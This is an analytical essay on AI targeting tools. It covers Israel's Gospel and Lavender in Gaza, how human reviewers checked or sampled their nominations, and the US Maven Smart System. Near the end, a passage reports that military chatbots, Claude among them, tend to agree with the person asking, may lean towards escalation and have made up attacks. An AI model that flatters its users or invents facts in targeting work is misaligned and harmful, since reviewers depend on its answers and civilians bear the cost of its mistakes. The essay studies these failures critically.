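
The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other physical targets to strike. According to a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, the software searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks and produces the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other military sites. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer places those that pass in a "target bank". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day once the army activated it in May 2021. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that these figures count nominated targets and don't show an equal rise in strikes.

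There is little testimony about how people reviewed the Gospel's output. Seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence spoke to reporters for +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023. *Everything is intentional*, a page by the campaign group BDS Movement, reproduces a passage in which one officer said the "emphasis is on quantity and not on quality".

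Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, according to *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine published with its sister site Local Call. The program learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looks for those characteristics in the rest of the population. Anyone who scores above the threshold becomes a potential target.

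The Post's sources said that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changed their address and phone number. Bombing makes people move house and borrow phones, so the war itself could raise civilians' scores. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations", though it did not have full access to Lavender's inputs. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, say that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, which would mean it learned from confirmed militants and people whose status was unknown, but not from confirmed civilians.

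"Where's Daddy?" tracked people whom staff had already marked. When one of them appeared to enter his family's home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who then marked the house for bombing. The program did not help decide whether the man was a militant. Fairly junior officers could add names to it, and one told the magazine that he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

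### Twenty seconds for each person

Six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate human targets during the war spoke anonymously to +972 and Local Call about Lavender. Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval, so their anonymity is not in itself a reason to doubt them, but it means outsiders can't check where each officer worked or what he could have seen. The Guardian published the same testimony, but its report is not separate confirmation because +972 had shared the material with it (Fortune, 2024). Some of the six defended the practice, which makes it less likely that they invented the story to discredit the army.

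Four of the sources said that Lavender had, at its peak, marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and potential targets. The number of them whom the IDF attacked or killed is unknown. A senior officer called B. said he spent 20 seconds on each person and checked dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to the person's voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant that the software had probably made a mistake.

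The 20 seconds covered only the step at which somebody was supposed to verify that the man was a militant, not the whole decision to bomb. Staff still had to link him to a house, wait for him to come home, choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the strike might kill. None of these later steps dealt with whether he was a militant.

Checking for a male voice could catch only some of the errors. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member gave his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. If so, fewer than half of the people wrongly nominated were women, and the check would have caught fewer than half of the errors even if nobody ever misheard a voice. The officers also said that the army had checked a sample by hand and knew that about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong. At that rate, 37,000 nominations would include 3,700 wrong ones,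 and more than 1,850 of those would pass the voice check.

B.'s account also suggests that he was quick more because the army had asked him to check so little than because of a long queue. Even 90 checks a day at 20 seconds each take only half an hour, though he may have had other duties. At five minutes each, they would take seven and a half hours, roughly a working day.

The testimony describes only an early phase of the war, so the reported 20-second reviews are not evidence of how reviewers worked later. The officers also disagree about when that phase took place. Some said the army gave general permission to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said the tracking programs took in everyone on those lists only a few weeks later, once ground forces had entered Gaza. But an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two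 and stopped mainly to save bombs. By April 2024, according to the sources, the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to bomb in their homes, partly because of American pressure.

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. Nadav Shoshani, a military spokesman, said that an intelligence officer and a field commander had to approve every intelligence target (UPI, 2024).

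A longer IDF statement (2024), last updated in October 2026, sets out the procedure. The Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, and the analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike it, after a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm. Nobody may identify a person as a target solely because he appears in Lavender. The IDF says the tools make analysts better informed and less likely to make mistakes.

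The IDF's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with what one of its officers said before the war. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to +972. He also stressed that people make the decisions. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it scores people in this way.

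The rest of the statement describes what the rules require, which the officers mostly didn't dispute. The IDF told +972 that it examines each target individually, but it has not said how long analysts spent on Lavender's nominations in October 2023, or how many they rejected. Elliott observes that it did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. The IDF could have security reasons for withholding this information, but without it the public cannot tell how closely staff followed the rules. The National (2024) reported that David Omand, a former head of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, urged people not to jump to conclusions because the IDF had given nobody independent access to the system.

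### Whether both accounts can be true

Elliott suggests that the military is describing how it designed the tools, while the officers are describing how people used them. He hypothesises that a program for organising intelligence became a way of validating targets once the war began and the pressure to strike increased.

The Post's investigation drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. Before the war, analysts had to confirm each entry in the target bank with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. A nomination from Lavender needed two pieces of intelligence from human work, but two people said the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. Vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza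 division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all, and at certain times staff had to confirm only that the target was male. One person thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but said "they sometimes cut all the work".

Review therefore seems to have varied between units and from week to week. Both investigations report that reviewers sometimes checked only that the target was male, and they appear to draw on at least some different sources, so this probably happened. How often is unknown, and we can't infer from one analyst's five hours of vetting how carefully a colleague checked a nomination approved in seconds.

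A separate dispute concerns Fire Factory, a program for planning strikes. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, the Israeli academics who defend the army's process, say it combines developing targets with analyzing which weapons to use. Elliott thinks this weakens a useful barrier between the staff who identify targets and those who attack them. Brian Cox, the former US military lawyer, replied that the two staffs work closely together for good reason and that separating them would put civilians at greater risk. Cox may be right about cooperation in general, but cooperation protects civilians only if someone in the combined staff still checks who the target is.

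### Disputes inside Unit 8200

Israeli officers had argued about these tools for years before the war. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, had written a book under a pen name about the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. According to the Post, he and other intelligence leaders reorganised the unit around engineers, cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders they considered resistant to AI. By October 2023, about 60 per cent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier.

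Former commanders worried about a "religious attitude toward AI". An internal audit found that some software for processing Arabic handled important slang incorrectly. For example, Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the system could not tell a coded conversation from one about fruit. A reviewer who knew Arabic well might have noticed such an error in a transcript, but the unit was losing people with that skill.

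The people who wrote reports for senior commanders also did not specify whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former official doubted that they always knew. A commander who receives such a report can't be more sceptical of the software than of a trusted analyst, because he doesn't know which one produced the finding.

Some of these critics may have lost their positions or influence in the reorganisation, which would have given them a reason to blame it. Sariel declined to comment. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate.

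### What commanders chose

Much of the campaign's destructiveness came from policy. In earlier wars, +972's sources said, a "human target" was a senior operative whom the army could kill at home even with civilians around him, and officers built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October, the army applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. The IDF says that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target and that its legal policy did not change during the war. That may be correct as a matter of law, but it leaves open whether the army had previously chosen to bomb junior members in their homes.

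People also decided whom to count as an operative. One source who had worked with the data scientists said they trained Lavender partly on data about employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. He thought this made the program more likely to select civilians. According to B., when officers lowered the threshold, Lavender selected police and civil defence workers.

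Officers lowered the threshold for targeting someone on days when they ran out of targets. B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber's hostile summary of a later +972 article, traces similar pressure to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Two days into the bombing, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reportedly told the cabinet that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets. A reviewer who hears such demands knows that a rejection will be unwelcome, although none of these accounts describes a fixed monthly quota like the Phoenix programme's.

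Commanders also set limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. Two of +972's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, having previously allowed none. Sources said that on several occasions the army authorised killing more than 100 civilians to reach one senior commander. In the American campaign against Islamic State, General Peter Gersten needed special permission for a strike that might kill 15 civilians, and the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it weighs the expected harm of each strike individually.

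These limits also meant that a wrong nomination could kill more civilians. An officer who accepts 15 civilian deaths to kill one militant may approve a strike that kills 16 civilians if Lavender has picked the wrong man. But a strict limit could work as a check, because when commanders lowered the number, the same staff with the same software had to refuse strikes. B. said that when the army temporarily lowered it to five, it became "really difficult" to attack, because officers couldn't bomb a house when the whole family was at home.

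An officer identified as A. said the army bombed suspected militants at home "as a first option" because they were easier to find there. According to three sources, the army used only unguided bombs on suspected junior militants marked by Lavender, to save more expensive bombs. The IDF denies any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and says that most of its munitions were precision-guided.

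New software played little part in some of the destruction. According to the Post, the first wave of strikes drew on a target bank that analysts had compiled over years, and the army turned to the Gospel when the bank ran low. By its own figures, the IDF classified 1,329 of 2,687 targets in the first five days as "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 that the army hit such buildings to put pressure on civilians, while the air force's chief of staff said that every attack had a legitimate military target.

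Omand argues that if things are going wrong, "it's because human beings have the wrong rules". Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, makes a similar point in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, but adds that AI gives armies a rationale for being more violent and careless. Both are right about who bears responsibility, but the order to target every junior member of Hamas at home also depended on software. It would have achieved little if analysts had needed to identify and locate tens of thousands of people by hand. Lavender and the tracking programs made it possible to carry out the order within weeks.

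### Newer tools and the lack of an inquiry

The IDF has since adopted more AI. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* summarises a New York Times report based on interviews with nine senior Israeli and American security officials. It describes software that matches blurry faces to identities, compiles lists of potential airstrike targets and analyses Arabic messages through a chatbot. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), found that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the October attack. That figure measures computing, not how much of it contributed to targeting. The IDF told The Jerusalem Post that it follows a "meticulous process" whenever it uses such technology.

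*850,000 Marked*, from the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, reports that the arms company Elbit showed a slide crediting the army's digital command system with 850,000 "real-time intel targets" by the end of 2025. Elbit later said that the number reflected processed operational data, not enemy targets or strikes. If that is correct, nobody can use the figure to calculate how many nominations reviewers faced each day.

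No official inquiry appears to have published findings on how staff reviewed Lavender's nominations. The IDF says it investigates exceptional incidents. TRT Haber, again relaying +972, reports that the army had examined about 150 cases by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of strikes, and that no senior officer had stood trial. South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions. New testimony from soldiers appears in *Naza*, a 2026 documentary by Yuval Abraham of +972 and Rachel Szor, but there are still no public records showing how often reviewers rejected a nomination.

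### The five conditions in Gaza

The officers described most of the conditions for deference found in the Patriot cases, but those conditions arose for different reasons. Reviewers spent little time on each man, although attacking a suspected junior militant asleep at home was not urgent and the army could have left such men alone, as it had in earlier wars. One intelligence source said that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target", but the army had chosen how many targets to attack.

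The evidence available to reviewers was also less independent than it seemed. Hearing a male voice on a phone would not reveal that Lavender had linked the phone to the wrong man. The Post described another check, in which facial recognition compared photographs of people in their homes with pictures in Lavender's database. The comparison could help confirm that the man at home was the one on the list, but some soldiers worried that nobody had checked whether he was still an active militant.

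Lavender's reviewers could see more of the basis for its output than Patriot crews could see from their display. According to the Post, analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction. But +972's sources said nobody required them to look at it, and officers whose superiors want more targets will not slow down to read an explanation they are allowed to skip.

The pressure to approve came from superiors and from grief. B. said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is a serious argument for using the software, because angry officers choosing targets by hand might have made worse mistakes. It is a weaker argument for dropping the review, because a second person could have checked the evidence no matter whether a soldier or a program had proposed the target.

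The last condition, little experience of the machine being wrong, does not fit well. The officers using Lavender knew that it made mistakes and could describe the common ones. Reviewers may seldom have learned which of their own approvals were wrong, especially if, as TRT Haber's summary says, the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after the algorithm had marked them. But they knew the approximate error rate and accepted it, and one source said that "mistakes were treated statistically."

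Automation bias therefore only partly explains what these officers described. They didn't need to believe Lavender was right about a particular man, because the protocol required them to proceed even if they weren't sure. Training them to be more sceptical of software would have made little difference while their orders were to check only that the target was male.

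## Checking a sample instead of every target

The order to check only that a target was male followed a statistical test. About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged about 90 per cent of the selections correct, and the army then authorised the program's general use. After that, the sources said, the army in effect asked officers to treat Lavender's output as an order. B., the senior officer who described the 20-second reviews, said staff checked for Lavender's mistakes at first but came to rely on it.

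A single judgment about the program replaced thousands of judgments about individuals. Staff who approve a target this way are relying on the program's average accuracy.

The IDF says its rules require an independent check of every target. It has not published the sample, so the 90 per cent figure rests on anonymous testimony. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

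### Acceptance sampling in factories

The method comes from manufacturing, where it is called acceptance sampling. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards agency NIST, traces its early use to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet used it up, but shipping untested bullets risked failures in battle, so inspectors tested a random sample from each batch to decide whether to accept or reject the whole batch. The method also suits cases where checking everything would take too long, which is the reason one officer gave for not verifying every person Lavender marked.

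The buyer and the supplier agree beforehand on how many defects are tolerable. Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, gives an example of a plan that accepts a batch 95 per cent of the time if 1.5 per cent of its items are defective, and rejects it 90 per cent of the time if 10 per cent are. Testing 52 items and rejecting the batch if three or more are defective would give roughly these results.

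Lavender's reported error rate was also 10 per cent, so a batch with that many errors would usually fail this plan. The limits are only an example, and someone buying cheap screws might accept more defects. But that buyer is also the one who ends up with the bad screws, whereas people wrongly put on a target list have no say in how many mistakes are acceptable.

The American military helped to popularise sampling, but its purchasing rules limited what a sample could justify. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) classed a defect as critical if it was likely to endanger people who used or depended on the product, and it let the government make the supplier inspect every item for such defects. Even with an agreed tolerable defect rate, the supplier had no right to deliver an item it knew to be defective. The definition of a critical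 defect doesn't literally cover a man misidentified as a militant, because he isn't the user of a product, but the error can still endanger him.

Factory inspectors also had to keep sampling. A later edition, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), based its sampling plans on a series of batches made in "a stable environment". As far as practicable, each batch had to contain items of one type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. If inspectors rejected two batches within a run of five, they had to switch to stricter inspection. If five batches then failed the stricter inspection, inspectors had to stop accepting batches under the standard until the supplier had taken corrective action.

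The Department of Defense's *DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996) encouraged suppliers to prevent defects instead of relying on samples to detect them. According to the Lavender testimony, by contrast, the Israeli army checked a sample of targets early in the war and then relied on the program generally.

### What 30 mistakes in 300 would show

Suppose the army checked 300 people and found that Lavender was wrong about 30 of them. These numbers are invented, because the sources gave only a sample of "several hundred" and an accuracy of 90 per cent. The error rate in the whole list could be higher or lower than 10 per cent, because a random sample may contain unusually many or few mistakes. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If staff drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true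 rate.

For an observed error rate e in a sample of n people, one standard formula (the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96) is

[e + z²/(2n) ± z × √(e(1 − e)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 30 mistakes in 300, this gives a range of about 7 to 14 per cent. On a list of 37,000, the reported peak, that would mean roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people were wrongly marked. If the army had checked 900 people and found 90 mistakes, the range would narrow to between 8 and 12 per cent, or about 3,000 to 4,500 people. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the mistakes on the list but doesn't reduce them.

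The number of people marked does not show how many were killed, because the army may not have attacked everyone on the list, and strikes on correctly identified militants also killed other people. The calculation also assumes that the sample's error rate applied to the list at its largest, which the testimony does not establish.

A sample also cannot identify which people on the rest of the list are there by mistake. Analysts could remove the 30 they found, but they would expect about 3,670 more mistakes among the 36,700 people they had not checked. The trade magazine Quality Digest points out that any decision based on a sample extrapolates from measured items to unmeasured ones. That may be enough for a warehouse manager who needs a mostly sound batch of screws, but an officer approving a strike on a house needs to know whether the particular man inside was listed correctly. Lawyers disagree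 about whether the officer may rely on an average error rate.

Analysts arrived at the 90 per cent figure by checking several hundred cases and finding that some of the people were not militants. Checking the rest of the list the same way would presumably have exposed many of the other mistakes. If each case took half an hour (an invented figure), 200 analysts working eight hours a day could have checked all 37,000 in about 12 days. Reported vetting times in Gaza varied so widely that the real workload could have been far smaller or larger.

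### Lowering the threshold after the check

A sample measures a system's accuracy only at the threshold in use when staff drew it. If staff check a sample at a high threshold, are satisfied with the result and later lower the threshold to get more targets, they can't tell from that sample how many of the added targets are misidentified.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fighters found | 80% | 95% |
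| Share of other people wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 2% |
| Fighters on the list | 24,000 | 28,500 |
| Other people on the list | 2,910 | 19,400 |
| Share correct | 89% | about 60% |

The lower threshold adds 20,990 people to the list, and nearly four in five of them are not fighters. An officer who still called the list about 90 per cent accurate would be badly wrong, even though the original check was done honestly.

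The share correct falls so far because non-fighters outnumber fighters by about 32 to one. Each additional 0.1 per cent of non-fighters that the system flags adds 970 people to the list. A check can also go out of date even if the threshold stays the same, because fighters may become scarcer as they flee or as the army kills many of those on the list. If only 10,000 of the 1,000,000 people were fighters, the high threshold would produce a list that was 73 per cent correct.

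B. told +972 Magazine that the number of people Lavender marked "changed all the time" as officers moved the threshold. The published testimony does not mention a new sample after such a change, or give the threshold used for the original sample.

A new sample can be small. In the example above, staff could check 50 people a day and stop using the list if more than ten were wrong. At the high threshold, this rule would cause a false alarm on about one day in 60. After the change to the low threshold, it would miss the problem on fewer than one day in 500.

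Changing the threshold may also affect how well people recognise mistakes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, a 2026 experiment on face recognition, found that reviewers' performance depended on the algorithm that selected the pairs of faces and on its security setting. Reviewers wrongly accepted more of the false matches from one algorithm at one setting than from the others. A catch rate measured before a change in settings may therefore also be out of date.

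### Who decides what counts as correct

A factory inspector can test a bullet by firing it, but an analyst deciding whether a man is a militant usually has only more intelligence to consult. The same difficulty arises in less dangerous work. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, counts an answer as correct if it agrees with the label a person assigned, and acknowledges that some of those labels may be wrong.

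For Lavender, the meaning of "correct" is uncertain. +972's report describes the 90 per cent figure in one place as accuracy in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere says the other 10 per cent were not members of Hamas's military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so many people could have had some affiliation with it without being fighters. If the analysts counted any affiliation as correct, they may have marked the identification of a civil defence worker as correct.

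One source asked whether a person who helps Hamas without drawing a salary, or who used to belong to it, is an operative. If the analysts who checked the sample defined "operative" as loosely as the developers reportedly did when training the system, their check would have missed the resulting mistakes. Human Rights Watch notes that the military has banned Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank under Israel's broad legal definitions of hostile organisations. It warns that similar definitions would bias a system trained on them, but does not establish that Lavender's developers used them.

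The analysts also need evidence that the program did not use. If they see the same phone records, they may repeat its mistake, as the reviewers did in the Belgrade case. Suppose the analysts recognise only 60 per cent of the wrong identifications in their sample. If they found 30, the true number would be 50 of the 300 people, or 17 per cent. On a list of 37,000, that would be about 6,200 people. Analysts may also overcount mistakes by rejecting a real militant when they find no confirmation. The confidence interval does not account for either kind of error, because it measures only the uncertainty from random sampling.

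A good sample matters even more if developers trained Lavender without a set of confirmed civilians, as its reported training method implies, because they would have no direct way to measure how often the program flags civilians. Checking a sample of people on the list can show what share of them are correctly listed, but not how many fighters the program missed.

### Concentrated errors and changing phones

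A system can also be much less accurate for one group than it is on average. According to +972's sources, Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. In an invented list of 10,000 people, 1,000 have second-hand phones, and the program is wrong about 46 per cent of them and 6 per cent of the other 9,000. The overall error rate is 10 per cent, so a typical sample of 300 would contain 30 mistakes, just as before.

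About 14 of those mistakes would come from the 30 or so people in the sample with second-hand phones. Staff would notice the pattern only if they recorded which kind of phone each person had. Even then, with only about 30 people, the confidence interval for that group's error rate would run from about 30 to 64 per cent. The 1989 purchasing standard recommends sampling from each part of a varied batch in proportion to its size. Staff would need to check more than a proportional share of a small group with many suspected errors.

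*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found this kind of unevenness in American courts. It compared judges' bail decisions with those based on a risk-scoring tool alone. The tool alone would have produced substantially more false positives, meaning unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white arrestees.

Some nominations become wrong after the check because, as Human Rights Watch notes, people in a war may suddenly change phones. Suppose a list is 90 per cent correct and 2 per cent of the fighters' phones pass to civilians each week. If the program keeps treating each phone as the fighter's, only about 81 per cent of the list will be correct after five weeks.

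The enemy can also change its behaviour on purpose. A militant who learns that frequent changes of phone raise his score can keep one phone or pass his to someone else. A sample taken before militants adapted would then overstate the program's accuracy.

Continuous sampling could deal with some of these changes. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) sets out a mathematical method for a system that makes decisions one after another and gives each a confidence score. The method selects decisions for an auditor to review, aiming to keep the average error below a set limit with as few reviews as possible. It also allows for an opponent who changes tactics in response to earlier audits. But it assumes that the auditor always recognises and corrects an error, which is doubtful when the question is whether a man belongs to a militia. Even if the method works perfectly, it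 allows some errors in the decisions nobody reviews.

### The argument for sampling

The Lavender sample may have been a better test than earlier target lists received. The lists in Vietnam and Afghanistan also contained mistakes, but published accounts of those campaigns do not report an error rate from a random sample. A commander who knows that a program is wrong one time in ten is better informed than one who trusts an experienced analyst without knowing how often the analyst is wrong.

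B. similarly told +972 that the statistical approach "sets you to a certain norm and standard". People who build a list by hand may apply different standards to different names, and checking a sample could reveal that. This is a good reason to measure the accuracy of every list, whether people or software produced it.

Staff can measure accuracy and still check each target, so measuring accuracy isn't a reason to drop individual checks. A short list made by hand can also contain far fewer mistakes than Lavender's, even if a larger share of its entries are wrong.

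Another intelligence officer argued that only senior commanders justified an analyst's time, and that the army should accept the program's margin of error for junior militants. His position makes sense if analysts are scarce and a wrong decision about a commander matters more. But a mistaken strike on a family home does the same harm whatever the target's recorded rank, and killing a junior militant offers less military benefit to weigh against that risk. Harold Dodge, one of the statisticians who popularised acceptance sampling, wrote in 1942 that inspection should be stricter for more important characteristics, according to NIST. On a target list, the most important characteristic is whether the person is a fighter.

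### Using a sample alongside individual checks

Checking a sample is useful before an army adopts a system, because a bad result can keep the system out of service. It is useful again whenever staff change the system's threshold, its data or the area where they use it. Staff who examine the mistakes can also tell reviewers what to look for. If nearly half the mistakes involve second-hand phones, reviewers can spend more time finding out who has each phone.

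*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar division of work in hiring. In its example, an AI system's speech transcription makes more errors for certain applicants. Staff who oversee individual cases can ignore the AI's evaluation and assess an applicant themselves, while staff who oversee the whole system can warn the case staff or switch the evaluation off. A targeting staff could divide its work the same way, because the officer reviewing one man's file is unlikely to notice that the program's error rate has doubled, and the analyst who measures that rate cannot tell whether this man is a militant.

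Checking only a sample may be enough for tasks further from the strike. If software chooses which drone footage an analyst watches first and is wrong one time in ten, it wastes some of the analyst's time, but someone still has to look at a building before anyone decides to bomb it.

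## The Maven Smart System and the approval screen

The main American targeting system began as a way to sort drone footage. In 2017 US forces were filming far more than their analysts could watch, and the analysts sometimes got through as little as 4 per cent of it, according to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to search the video with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. The project has since produced the Maven Smart System, which supports nearly every step from the first detection to the order to fire.

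Much of what the public knows about Maven comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026 and has described her findings in several interviews. She spoke to hundreds of people, but outsiders can rarely check what she was told because the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, raises the possibility that officials sometimes gave Manson a curated view.

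### From drone video to a targeting system

Google supplied some of the early software. When its employees protested in 2018, the company said the work was for non-offensive uses only, and it later let the contract lapse. Manson found that targeting had been an aim from early on. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted a map with white dots that an operator could click to get the coordinates for an attack. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the map.

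In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested AI targeting at Fort Liberty in North Carolina. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes how a program scanned satellite images and prompted the soldiers to confirm that it had found a tank (a decommissioned one). Once they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, so a misread image could now lead to a strike on the wrong target.

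The Corps began using Maven to help Ukraine in 2022. A five-year contract then extended the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, according to Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). Late in 2024 the military added Anthropic's Claude, a large language model (software that reads and writes text), as Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

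### From a data feed to an approval

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher beside a road. The video enters Maven along with satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds. Computer vision marks the launcher as a possible target, and it appears on a digital map that Manson compares to Google Earth.

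Maven then combines the data from different sensors and scores it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), written by an artillery officer and law student, the system uses the result to queue targets by priority and fill in a target package for each. The article does not explain what the score measures, so a high place in the queue could mean that the launcher is important or that the system is confident it is a launcher.

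The next step is choosing a weapon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes munitions and an attack route. A commander can select a strike package by clicking on a screen. Previously, staff had to consult eight or nine systems. The request goes up the chain of command for approval and then to the firing unit. After the strike, Maven stores the damage assessment and can produce a new list of targets within minutes.

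Accounts of Claude's role in this differ. Manson told Mosley in *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026) that Claude can help with everything short of sign-off, including pairing weapons with targets. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that language models speed up the process but do not find targets through computer vision. According to Science Friday, the Washington Post reported that Claude had identified around 1,000 targets. These accounts may be compatible, because a program can pick targets out of intelligence reports without analysing images.

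Text matters as much as pictures to the person approving a strike. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) cites officials who say that Maven processes about 6 million pages a day. Manson told The Verge that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, produces some intelligence reports entirely by AI. A reviewer who checks a nomination against such a report may mistake it for a second source, although software drew both the report and the nomination from the same data.

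A chatbot can be a poor source of a second opinion because language models tend to agree with the person asking. Military officials told Manson that their chatbot tests its answers for this tendency, and for a bias towards escalation, before replying. She has not seen it do so. Other people she met in the military complained of chatbots that made up attacks.

### The steps that remain human

Before Maven, people carried out six steps in the 18th Airborne Corps' decision cycle. They judged the overall approach, assessed the data, decided to act, communicated the decision, fired, and reported what had happened. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that computers were replacing people at three of these steps and that people only supervised a fourth. According to The Verge's interview with her, people still did the other two, deciding to act and taking the action.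 Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, so practice in the Iran war may have differed.

If it was similar, US officials can truthfully say that a human decides on every strike. But software now does much of the work of assessing the data, which is the step where someone might discover that the supposed launcher is a lorry carrying pipes.

The step between approval and firing can also be automatic. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan that once a human approves a target, the company's software can connect the sensor to the weapon (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In one example, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. The company says each military chooses how far to automate.

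General Chris Donahue, a former commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, agreed that Maven is a weapons system and predicted that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated", according to Kraus. His opinion supports the argument that Directive 3000.09, which excludes systems that are not weapons, should apply to Maven, though it does not settle Maven's legal status.

### Targets processed, proposed and struck

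The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 comes from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study published by a Georgetown University research centre. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team interviewed people who had built or used the system and watched one exercise. The study is about how the Army developed the software and deliberately omits operational details, so the comparison is evidence of efficiency but not of accuracy. The exercises also used practice targets, with no civilians living nearby.

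Army leaders hoped the system would let units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. If 20 people did nothing but decide, they would have 72 seconds for each decision, about the same as on the invented busy day described earlier. An Army general said a "target pass" now took less than a minute, C4ISRNet reported in 2024. He may have meant only the time needed to send a target to a weapon.

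An official told Manson that the technology had raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models raised it to as many as 5,000. The Verge describes these as targets hit, while GZERO Media describes the 1,000 and 5,000 as targets the system could process. GZERO Media's description fits the war better, because no published count of strikes on Iran comes close to 5,000 in a day.

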